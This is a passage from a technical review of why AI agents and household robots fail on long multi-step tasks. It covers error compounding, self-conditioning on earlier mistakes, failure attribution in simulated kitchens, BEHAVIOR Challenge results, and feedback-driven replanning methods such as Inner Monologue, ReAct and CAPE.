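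Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and earlier wrong sums make another wrong sum more likely.

Larger models avoided the decline caused by length alone, but not the decline caused by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they still got worse as the errors in it increased.

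Self-conditioning matters when the agent can repair a mistake, because it may make another before it has repaired the first. That would lower r in the recovery formula. Self-conditioning can't explain why perfect runs become rare, since a perfect run has no errors in its history.

### What reasoning changes

The results so far come from models that answered immediately. Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

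Ordinary models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step, meaning that they made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Asking models to recheck their earlier total gave mixed results. Reinforcement learning may have helped thinking models avoid self-conditioning by training them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Removing their earlier reasoning from the history may also have helped. The researchers found no references to previous answers in the thinking models' new reasoning.

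Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary without reasoning, while GPT-5 added 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 with it, at 80% accuracy or better. Those are 2025 models, and self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for current planners that reason before each action.

Self-conditioning is also harder to identify outside a controlled test. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld looked similar to self-conditioning. But nobody had altered the histories of those runs to test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones. An agent may search the same empty cabinet twice because of its earlier mistakes, or because it still hasn't found the mug.

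### Is the decline faster than independent errors predict?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which take up to five minutes, and 22.2% of long tasks, which take 30 minutes to two hours. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones with independent errors, the model would have completed 0.758^4 = 33.0% of them. The researchers conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would explain.

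Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives a different impression:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed for long tasks | Observed for very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
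| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. Even the gap for Qwen3 30B could be chance. Its success rate on short tasks has a margin of error of 8.6 points, so the prediction could be anywhere from 20% to 51%. On medium tasks, which Khanal and colleagues treat as two short ones, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. Together, these results show no consistent departure from independent errors.

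The number four is also a rough guess. Some long document tasks take a person 45 to 60 minutes but need only four to eight tool calls. That may be why the average score for document work, with partial credit, fell only from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones. In software, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to clustered errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. For a given average error rate, though, clustering can make error-free runs more common. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all kitchens and fails at 10% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 5%, so the simple formula gives a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. The true figure is 56%, the average of 100% and 12%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway.

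### Does accuracy fall during a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial text task, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a word. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

This is evidence against a constant error rate, but some of the fall may come from earlier mistakes carried forward. If a model gets an account balance wrong, its later balances can be wrong even if it handles every later transaction correctly. Sinha and colleagues' scoring avoids this problem, so their results are stronger evidence that the later steps themselves become less reliable.

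A formula that assumes the same accuracy at every step described success fairly well. Mittal fitted three candidate curves for each model and task, and this one fit best in 28 of 36 cases. In most of the other eight, a strong model stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped suddenly.

In one task, models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four links, in 87% with eight and in 13% with 16. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded in about 76% of runs with 16 links. Other models' results were erratic. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 100% of runs with two links, 7% with four, 13% with eight and 33% with 16. Each percentage probably comes from about 15 runs, so the apparent improvement after four links may be luck.

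Studies disagree on whether shortening the context helps. Mittal found that each doubling of task length reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with a shortened one. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns helped, but their task is unusual because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In Mittal's tests, cutting the history may have removed useful work along with the mistakes, so which information is removed probably matters more than how much.

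Failed runs often go wrong early. In 88 failed runs that Claude annotated for Wang, Wen and colleagues, the earliest mistake that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through. If an agent makes several mistakes at random points, the earliest is likely to be near the start, so the first steps are not necessarily the hardest. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also found that software and science agents often failed to recover from a first mistake.

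### Longer tasks can also be harder tasks

A long task may contain a difficult step that a short one doesn't. Comparing unrelated short and long tasks therefore can't show whether an agent failed because the task had more steps, because one step was harder, or because its earlier actions made later ones harder.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a fairer test. Researchers first run the agent on each stage separately, starting from a state in which everything before it has gone well. Multiplying those success rates gives a prediction for the whole task, which they compare with complete runs. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 0.8^4 = 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, there is a gap to explain. The *horizon residual* measures this gap as

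Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps by repairing mistakes. The residual doesn't show what caused a gap.

The clearest example that Peng and colleagues cite is ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. The bugs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the agents' earlier changes, which made some bugs harder to fix.

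Another approach is to lengthen tasks deliberately. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by adding necessary steps to existing tasks or joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and forgotten constraints caused a larger share of failures. Agents controlling simulated robots could fail after only a few steps, at lengths that agents on websites handled well. A joined task also requires the agent to keep track of several goals, so this method can make individual decisions harder as well as increasing their number.

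Success doesn't always fall steadily as tasks get longer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) grouped website tasks by the minimum number of steps each required. Qwen3.5's success fell fairly steadily as this minimum rose, while agents from Anthropic and OpenAI kept up their performance to higher step counts. An agent with high accuracy per step can look unaffected by length until tasks get much longer.

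### What changes when the actions are physical

Most of these measurements come from text or software. Sinha and colleagues tested arithmetic, Mittal used artificial text tasks, and Khanal and colleagues tested computer work. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied failed runs in question answering and programming. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on the difference between what models can do in one step and what they can reliably finish over many, but it excludes robotic manipulation. It also leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

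The formulas apply to robots too, but with different numbers. Robot movement is noisy, so a gripper may miss a mug even when the planner has chosen the right action. If each grasp works 90% of the time, ten in a row all work only 35% of the time. If the robot notices each miss and can make up to three independent attempts, each grasp works 99.9% of the time, and all ten work 99% of the time. Retrying fixes random errors fairly easily, but it won't help if the robot has misjudged where the handle is.

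The robot also has to notice that it missed. Software often returns an error message, but a robot gets no such message when a mug slips behind a toaster. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that repeatedly drops a block because its gripper fails at random. Its reasoning is otherwise correct, but it doesn't look again to find out where the block has gone. When part of the state is hidden, the agent may never start an easy repair.

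Some of a robot's mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone the way software can often restore an earlier version of a file. In the earlier example with 20 steps, a 5% error rate and an 80% repair rate, success was 82%. If a quarter of the errors are irreversible and the robot repairs 80% of the rest, it repairs 60% overall, and success falls to 67%. Faster detection can't repair irreversible errors, so the robot has to avoid making them.

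Robots can also complete far fewer tasks than their success at a single sub-goal suggests. Shridhar and colleagues' 2019 ALFRED model scored 89% at heating objects. If it had done as well on all 7.5 sub-goals of an average task, it would have completed about 42% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but it completed at most 0.5%. Other sub-goals were probably harder than heating, and the model also had to continue from whatever situation its earlier actions had created.

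A single value of p can hide large differences between steps. A task with nine steps that each work 99% of the time and one grasp that works half the time has a success rate of 46%. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, while making the grasp work 90% of the time would raise it to 82%.

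## At which stage do long robot tasks break down?

Improving a robot's success on long tasks requires knowing which steps fail. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for those steps in simulated kitchens, where a robot had to handle objects and drive between counters and appliances. Their vision-language-action model (VLA) succeeded on 80% of single tasks but completed only 19% of tasks that chained such skills.

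The chained tasks were the 20 benchmark tasks in RoboCasa365 that require the robot to move between work areas. They average 4.55 subtasks each. Scrubbing a cutting board has two, steaming food in the microwave has six, and packing identical lunches has 15. Kimi K3, a general model from Moonshot AI, acted as planner and gave the VLA one short instruction at a time. The VLA drove the base or moved the arm for 350 control steps, and then the planner looked at the new scene and decided whether to continue, retry or move on. Each task had five runs, and 81 of the 100 runs failed.

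### Does compounding explain the gap?

If each subtask succeeds 80% of the time and errors are independent, success falls to 19% at n = ln 0.19 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.4 subtasks. Only the lunch-packing task is longer than that. Wang, Li and colleagues also averaged 0.8^n over the actual lengths of the tasks:

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 subtasks | 13 | 49.6% | 23.1% |
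| 5–15 subtasks | 7 | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| All | 20 | 41.0% | 19.0% |

Compounding alone would therefore produce about 59 failures in 100 runs, leaving another 22 unexplained. If anything, this prediction should have been too high, because it assumes one attempt at each subtask and the planner could order retries.

The shortfall also appears in the short tasks. In both groups, the robot succeeded a little less than half as often as predicted. A success rate of about 64% per subtask would give 19% overall, so the robot only had to be somewhat worse at each skill than the single-task test suggested.

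One likely reason is that each skill in a chain starts in whatever state the previous one left. The robot's base may be at an awkward angle, or the arm may have pushed the next object out of place. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of chained VLA skills which found that completing one skill doesn't necessarily meet the preconditions of the next.

There are other possible reasons. The 80% is an average, so the chained tasks may rely on the harder skills. The planner can also choose the wrong skill, which a single-skill test can't detect.

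### Which error gets the blame?

A failed run usually contains several errors, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing one as the cause of failure. They first marked every subtask that went wrong, using the video, the planner's messages and the simulator's record of where everything was. They then checked whether the robot completed that subtask within its next three attempts at replanning, or at any later point in the run. If it did, they excluded the error. From the remaining errors, they chose the earliest one that kept the robot from completing the task.

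For example, if the robot never manages to pick up a mug but still tries to put it in a cabinet, the cause of failure is the grasp. If it picks up the mug on the second try but then drops it beside the cabinet, the cause is the placement.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex suggested causes for each run, and human reviewers made the final choice. Three reviewers independently checked 30 failures and all chose the same broad category for 26 of them.

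| Cause | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21.0% |
| Navigation and base position | 21 | 25.9% |
| Local manipulation | 43 | 53.1% |

In nine of the planning failures, the planner chose the wrong place or container for an object. In others, it put subtasks in the wrong order. One task is to open a cabinet, move the bread inside it to a basket, and carry the basket to the dining counter. A planner that loses track of its progress might have the robot carry the basket while it is still empty, even though the robot can do every step.

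In 11 of the 21 navigation failures, the robot approached badly or stopped in a poor position. Wang, Li and colleagues estimated from successful training runs that the target should be within 0.75 metres and is out of reach beyond one metre. Suppose a robot stops 1.1 metres from a mug it has to pick up. It's at the right counter and the mug is in view, so it has arrived by any ordinary measure of navigation, and the planner issues a grasp command. But the arm can't reach the mug, and every retry will fail in the same way until the base moves.

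In the manipulation failures, the robot had the right plan and was in a suitable place. Ten of these failures were misaligned or empty grasps. In others, the robot put an object down in the wrong position, let it slip or knocked something over. An error of a few centimetres hardly matters when the robot is driving across a kitchen, but it can be enough to make the gripper miss an object.

### Repairing one stage at a time

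Wang, Li and colleagues then added four repairs without retraining the VLA.

The first was a card describing how to do the task, which the planner consulted as it worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the card by finding a relevant demonstration in the training data and summarising its goal, the order of its subtasks, some key images and the signs of completion.

The second was a visual memory. The planner could send a query such as "Where was the basket last seen?", and another model returned the 16 most relevant images from earlier in the run, with a short summary of what had happened.

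The third repair corrected the robot's position. Before each manipulation, software located the target in the camera image and calculated its distance from depth measurements. If the target was slightly too far away, the robot shifted its base by up to 25 centimetres without turning. If the target was more than a metre away, the software mapped nearby obstacles and planned a route to a better position. The check considered only distance, so the robot could pass it in a position where its arm would hit a cabinet door.

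The fourth corrected the gripper's position in a similar way. It estimated the target's position and the direction its surface faced, moved the gripper by up to 30 centimetres, and let the VLA try again. In one run of a task that involved placing fruit on a cake plate, the planner used it to retry after the first placement failed.

The researchers added the repairs in that order and reran the same 100 starting situations each time. The last column shows what had caused the failure in the runs that each repair turned into successes.

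| Repair added | Success | Runs gained / lost | Earlier cause of the gained runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | – | – |
| Task cards | 25% | 8 / 2 | 5 planning, 1 navigation, 2 manipulation |
| Visual memory | 29% | 7 / 3 | 4 planning, 1 navigation, 2 manipulation |
| Base adjustment | 40% | 15 / 4 | 11 navigation, 4 manipulation |
| Gripper adjustment | 47% | 10 / 3 | 1 navigation, 9 manipulation |

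The repairs mostly helped the runs they were meant to help, which is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. The overall improvement is also clear, since the full system gained 30 successful runs and lost only two. But base adjustment is the only repair whose individual effect is too large to attribute to chance. Removing it from the full system also reduced success the most, from 47% to 35%, while removing any other repair reduced it to between 39% and 41%.

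The task cards seem to depend on demonstrations from the same simulator. With cards made from videos of humanoid robots in real homes, the system scored 40%, about the same as the 39% it scored without cards. The cards may therefore give the planner more information about how RoboCasa365 divides up its tasks than about how to do housework.

The planner had a 45% success rate when it requested the 32 most relevant images from memory, compared with 35% when it received 32 evenly spaced images at every turn.

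### Do the repairs work elsewhere?

Without changing the design further, Wang, Li and colleagues tested the same 20 tasks with new room layouts and object positions. The baseline completed 18% and the full system 49%, so the repairs also helped outside the original 100 situations.

On five tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities, success rose from 14% to 37%. A new VLA had to be trained for this environment, so the repairs transferred but the movement skills did not. On a real two-armed robot, the baseline succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the full system in 13 of 20. The two real tasks were carrying a storage box from a cabinet to a table and serving a meal. Twenty attempts per system is few, but the improvement appeared in both tasks.

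Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that finding and fixing the current bottleneck is better than making the whole policy stronger, but their own comparison includes a strong counterexample. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a VLA with no separate planner and none of these repairs, completed 44% of the original runs and 45% of the new ones. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. Scaling up the policy evidently also works if a company can afford that much data.

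### Robots, websites and precision

Wang, Bai and colleagues reached a different conclusion, mostly blaming planning and memory for failures in their lengthened tasks. Robot agents failed after fewer steps than web agents in these tasks. For example, an agent that can reliably move one coloured cube may fail completely when a task needs three such steps, whereas even a simple web task, such as buying headphones under a price limit, takes at least eight actions.

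They suggest that the difference depends on how an environment changes, how much of it the agent can see and what its actions do, but they didn't test these factors separately. The size of an action probably explains much of the difference, since stacking a cube takes many small movements and clicking a button takes only one. The contrast is also less clear in their main results, which count a task's subtasks rather than its actions. By that count, web agents collapsed early too.

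The seven failure categories include planning errors, forgotten instructions and false assumptions, but none for an inaccurate movement. Even when a robot kept dropping its block, that counted as an "environment" failure. The scheme has to fit databases as well as robots, so it can't really show that manipulation is the bottleneck.

*EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared long tasks with precise ones. It tested four VLAs, without a separate planner, on 26 simulated tasks. A task counted as long if it took at least 2,000 simulation steps, or about 33 seconds. XVLA succeeded on 28.9% of short tasks and 13.5% of long ones. But π0.5 succeeded on 36.9% of long tasks, and no model exceeded about 43% on short ones, so π0.5's success rate was at most about six points lower on long tasks than on short ones.

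Precision mattered much more. π0.5 succeeded on 51.9% of tasks that allowed errors of ten centimetres or more, and on no more than 11.3% of those that required accuracy within a centimetre. The best model on these precise tasks, π0, reached only 21.7%. The tasks differ in other ways, and some are both long and precise, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Gao and colleagues didn't label the cause of each failure, so their explanation for XVLA's drop, that its design makes it worse at linking actions to later results, is a guess.

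### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly competition on simulated household tasks. In the 2026 demonstrations, people took an average of nearly six minutes per task. A robot fully succeeds only if it satisfies every goal condition. It also receives a Q-score, the average share of goal conditions it satisfies. The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 figures come from He and colleagues, whose team came second. All the figures are for hidden test situations.

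| Entry | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, 50 tasks | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 winner, The North Star, 100 tasks | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 second place, He and colleagues | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 third place, Cyber | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| 2026 fourth place, Anyverse | 32.0% | 0.498 |

The best success rate nearly quadrupled in a year, even though the organisers cut the time limit from twice to one and a half times the average human time. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system succeeded 38.1% of the time in public test situations, compared with 11.2% for the previous winner, so easier new tasks don't explain the improvement.

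Self-reported scores need more caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives 45.4% for A²-MEAS in public test situations, but Anyverse's entry under that name scored 32.0% in the hidden ones. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) bans entrants from repeating a test and submitting only the best result, a practice that can inflate scores. When He and colleagues picked the best of their own past runs for each situation, their success rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. Their system can evidently do most of these tasks sometimes. Three independent attempts with a 40% chance each would produce at least one success 78% of the time, a similar figure.

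Results on individual tasks again suggest that a task's length matters less than its hardest movement. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) lists turning on a radio as an example of a simple task. The system from He and colleagues turned on a radio in 20 of 30 attempts, picked up trash in all 30, and attached a camera to a tripod only twice.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, labelled failures by hand for ten tasks, comparing their winning 2025 entry with the new VLA they trained for 2026. When a run failed for several reasons, they divided the failure equally among those reasons, so the counts aren't whole numbers.

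| Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate grasping or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order of actions | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%, but dexterity failures stayed about as common as before. Larchenko and colleagues think these failures persisted because more runs now reach the difficult movements. When they reviewed the videos, they saw the new model recover from bad grasps more often.

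They traced many of the 2025 ordering errors to their training data. Some demonstrations continued after the task was complete, and training on those extra movements often led the robot to stop too early. The remedy was to cut the ends off the recordings, although to an observer the robot would have seemed to have lost track of the plan.

### How much the blame depends on the system

The same thing happened to Wang, Li and colleagues' robot as they repaired it. Manipulation caused 53% of failures at the start and 89% (47 of 53) in the finished system, where navigation caused five and planning only one. Anyone who tested only the finished system would have concluded that planning was solved and that robots only needed to get better at manipulation.

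Among runs that didn't fail because of planning or navigation, the share that failed at manipulation fell from 69% (43 of 62) before the repairs to 50% (47 of 94) afterwards. The number of manipulation failures still rose by four, because six runs that had failed at planning and six that had failed at navigation now got far enough to fail at manipulation instead.

This also means that a failure count can overstate the value of a repair. Planning caused 17 failures, so perfect planning could have added at most about 17 successes. Only nine of those 17 runs succeeded under the full system, which had all four repairs. Of the other eight, one failed at planning again and seven failed at navigation or manipulation.

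The results also depend on how each study assigns blame. Wang, Li and colleagues ignore errors that the robot recovers from, so a missed grasp counts as a manipulation failure only if the planner can't find a way around it. A better planner would therefore reduce the number of "manipulation" failures without any change to the arm. Larchenko and colleagues would divide the same run between two causes if they saw two, and Wang, Bai and colleagues would give it several labels.

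Some systems don't have these stages. Xiaomi Robotics 1 has no separate planner, so if it puts bread in the wrong basket, an observer can't easily tell whether it chose the wrong basket or missed the right one.

Still, the robot studies agree that fine manipulation is hard. It was the largest cause of failure in both sets of hand-labelled runs, and precise tasks were the hardest for π0.5 in EBench. It was also GPT-6 Astra's main weakness when Larchenko and colleagues used Astra in place of their VLA on 14 tasks that were especially hard for the VLA. After practising each task, Astra achieved a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA, which means that much of the VLA's trouble on these tasks can't have come from the limits of the robot's body. But Astra still had difficulty with pouring and exact placement.

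Researchers can separate a bad grasp from a bad starting position by testing the same skill from different states. ManiUnit, a benchmark described by He and colleagues, restores the simulator to the middle of a task, shifts the robot's base or changes its joint angles, and measures whether the next skill still works. If a grasp that normally succeeds fails after a small shift of the base, the problem is the starting position, even though a video would show the gripper missing the object.

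## How does feedback correct a plan during a run?

Even a sensible plan sometimes goes wrong while the robot carries it out. An *open-loop* system runs the whole plan without using the results of its steps, while a *closed-loop* system uses the result of each step to choose the next one. The errors a closed-loop system can correct depend on what the feedback contains.

Suppose a robot is holding a mug and its next step is to put the mug in the microwave, but the microwave is closed. Different kinds of feedback lead to different next steps:

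| What the feedback covers | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the last skill worked | "put mug in microwave: failed" | try again, or guess at a cause |
| What is in the scene | "mug in gripper, microwave closed" | open the microwave |
| Why the action failed | "the microwave must be open" | open the microwave |
| How far the task has progressed | "mug not yet hot" | keep working on the heating |
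| What a person knows or wants | "that microwave is broken" | find another way to heat the mug |

A bare failure report is the easiest to produce, but the planner may respond by pushing the mug against the closed cabinet door again. A scene description helps only if the planner infers that the closed door is the problem. The progress report doesn't get the door open, but it should stop the planner from putting a cold mug in the cabinet.

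The planner can *retry* by running the same skill again, *repair* the plan by adding or changing one step and keeping the rest, or *replan* by rewriting all the remaining steps. Retrying makes sense if the gripper slipped, but it won't get a mug into a microwave whose door is closed. Adding a step to open the door is a repair, and it may require another, since a one-armed robot has to put the mug down first. If the microwave is broken, the robot needs a new plan.

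### The founding experiment

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) turned feedback into text and added it to the language model's prompt between steps. When a grasp failed, for example, the prompt showed "pick up the water" followed by "success: no", and the model then wrote the next step. They didn't train the language model, but its prompt included a few examples of a robot retrying after a failure, or choosing a different drink when the intended one wasn't on the list of visible objects.

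In one experiment, a real robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort toy fruit and bottles onto separate plates. Some objects were hidden at the start, and the researchers added random errors to the arm's movements so it would sometimes miss. Each version of the system had ten runs per task.

| Feedback | Finish the stack | Sort the objects | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
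| Visible objects after each step | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success or failure after each step | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both after each step | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The success rate rose from 20% to 90%, or from 4 of 20 runs to 18, a difference too large to be luck. Updated object lists and success reports fixed different problems. Two of the three blocks were already stacked, and the camera couldn't see the lower one. A planner that never updated its list of objects might move the upper block onto the loose one and stop, leaving the hidden block behind. A planner without success reports had no basis for retrying a pick that had missed.

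The second experiment took place in a kitchen, with SayCan as the baseline. All versions kept SayCan's value functions. A trained detector decided whether each skill had worked by comparing images from before and after it. In half the conditions, people interfered to make skills fail.

| Instructions | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking things up | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
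| Fetching and carrying | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Picking things up, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and carrying, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All trials | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The gains were largest when people interfered. SayCan, which doesn't check whether a skill worked, almost never recovered.

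The individual cells are weak evidence, though, because the 120 trials cover 18 cells, an average of fewer than seven each. The row that goes from 0% to 25% to 75% could be zero, one and three successes out of four trials. With about 40 trials per system, the overall improvement from 30.8% to 60.4% is fairly convincing, but the part that came from adding object lists could be due to chance.

People also supplied the kitchen's object lists, so the 60.4% doesn't measure the performance of an autonomous robot. When Huang and colleagues tried an automatic object detector on ten kitchen episodes, it missed 28% of the objects.

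Progress reports were tested only in a simulator, on eight block-moving tasks with 50 runs each. The planner stacked all the blocks in 4% of runs with a list of objects, 10% with success reports added, and 26% when it instead got progress reports, which list the subgoals achieved so far. A success report covers only the latest action, so it won't show that the robot has knocked over a tower it built earlier. The planner with progress reports also wrote out its reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

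Feedback from people appears only in case studies. In one, the robot had to put any two blocks in a bowl but couldn't lift the purple one. After a person said the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task.

### Reasoning about each observation

In *ReAct* (2022), the language model writes a thought, then an action, and the environment returns an observation. With the mug, the thought might be that the microwave is closed and must be opened first. The action would be "open microwave 1", and the observation would describe what is inside. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the prompt, where it can still guide the model's actions many steps later.

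ReAct completed 71% of ALFWorld tasks in its best trial. In their best trials, a variant modelled on Inner Monologue completed 53% and a version that acted without writing thoughts completed 45%. BUTLER completed 37%.

Both ReAct and the version without thoughts received the result of every action, so the comparison measures how much reasoning helps a model use feedback, not how well it would do without feedback. The benefit was also not very stable, since ReAct's worst trial completed only 48% of tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the benefits depend on prompt examples that closely match the task. ReAct's score also depends on the model. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports 70.9% with PaLM and 78.4% with GPT-3 on the 134 ALFWorld test tasks.

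### Explaining why an action failed

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) examined how much detail about a failure a planner needs. It built on the 2022 method of translating GPT-3's steps into VirtualHome actions. When an action violates a precondition, CAPE adds an error message to the prompt and the language model writes a corrective step. The least detailed message is just "Task Failed". A second version names the action and the object, and a third also gives the violated precondition, such as having a free hand.

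The CAPE paper also tests *resampling*, which gives the model no message. If an action is impossible, resampling tries the other candidates for that step until one can run. This comparison checks whether CAPE helps only because it allows more attempts.

The table shows the results for 100 tasks in seven simulated homes. An error counts as resolved if the plan gets past that step before the next error.

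| Method | Plans that run | Plans judged correct | Corrections per plan | Errors resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 72.5% | 38.2% | – | – |
| Resampling | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.67 | 4% |
| "Task Failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.08 | 26% |
| Action and object named | 97.9% | 42.2% | 0.93 | 33% |
| Precondition named | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.72 | 42% |
| Precondition named, with three example repairs | 98.6% | 47.0% | 0.89 | 64% |

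Extra attempts alone achieved very little. Resampling made more than seven corrections per plan, and almost a quarter of the plans still could not run. Its candidates were all versions of the same step, which doesn't help when a different step has to come first, such as opening a closed door.

Most of the improvement in executability came with the two-word message. More detail helped the model resolve a larger share of errors, but it raised correctness by only 1.5 points until the researchers added examples. Correctness reached 49.6% when they also used a new formula for matching steps to actions.

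SayCan did worse than CAPE here even with perfect information about which actions were possible. All of its plans ran, but raters judged only 28.9% correct. If the microwave is closed, SayCan rules out putting the mug in, but it gives its language model no cue to open the door. It may then choose another action that is possible but useless.

On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, detail in the feedback seemed to matter more. Raters judged 18% of plans correct when the message was just "Task Failed", 32% when it named the precondition, and 45% with examples as well. The test covered only six tasks in two settings. CAPE also needs someone to write preconditions for every skill.

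*REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou et al., 2024) uses a VLM to diagnose failures, so nobody has to list the possible causes in advance. In one simulated task, the robot has to find a green apple. It looks in a cabinet, then tries to open the microwave and fails. The VLM reports that a kettle is in front of the door, and the planner adds a step to move the kettle.

REPLAN completed this task in 8 of 10 runs. Without the VLM, it could still replan but completed only 2, because the planner didn't know about the kettle. Without replanning, it completed none.

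Over all eight tasks, success was 86.25% for the full system, 37.5% without the VLM and 32.5% without replanning. The drop without the VLM overstates the value of diagnosing failures, because one task is to put a cube in the crate of the same colour, and the robot needs the VLM to see the colours.

A useful explanation can be much simpler than this. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) adds two yes-or-no signals to the camera image. One shows whether the robot tried to handle something more than 1.5 metres away, and the other shows whether an obstacle is in its path. The first signal would indicate to a planner that the robot's base needs to move.

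### Replanning around what the robot has seen

A plan can depend on an object that is missing or isn't where the planner expected. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3 write a sequence of subgoals for each ALFRED task, and a separate controller carried them out. If an action failed, or the controller spent too many steps on one subgoal, GPT-3 wrote a new continuation of the plan from a prompt that now included the completed subgoals and the objects seen so far.

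In one example, an agent is asked to cook a potato and put it in the recycle bin. It can't find a potato but has seen a fridge, so it revises its plan to look there. Later it can't find a recycle bin but has seen a garbage can, so it revises the plan again.

Replanning had a small measured benefit. In unfamiliar rooms, it raised success from 11.58% to 13.41% when the agent received only the goal, and from 15.83% to 16.42% when it also received step-by-step instructions. The controller was a large part of the problem, because a robot gains more from a better plan when it is better at carrying plans out. When Song and colleagues replaced the controller with a near-perfect one that could teleport to objects, replanning raised success from 42.68% to 47.32% on a separate set of tasks.

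LLM-Planner replans only when the agent gets stuck, so it can't catch a plan that runs smoothly but leads to the wrong result. *GraphThink* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates the plan after each completed subtask as well as after an action error.

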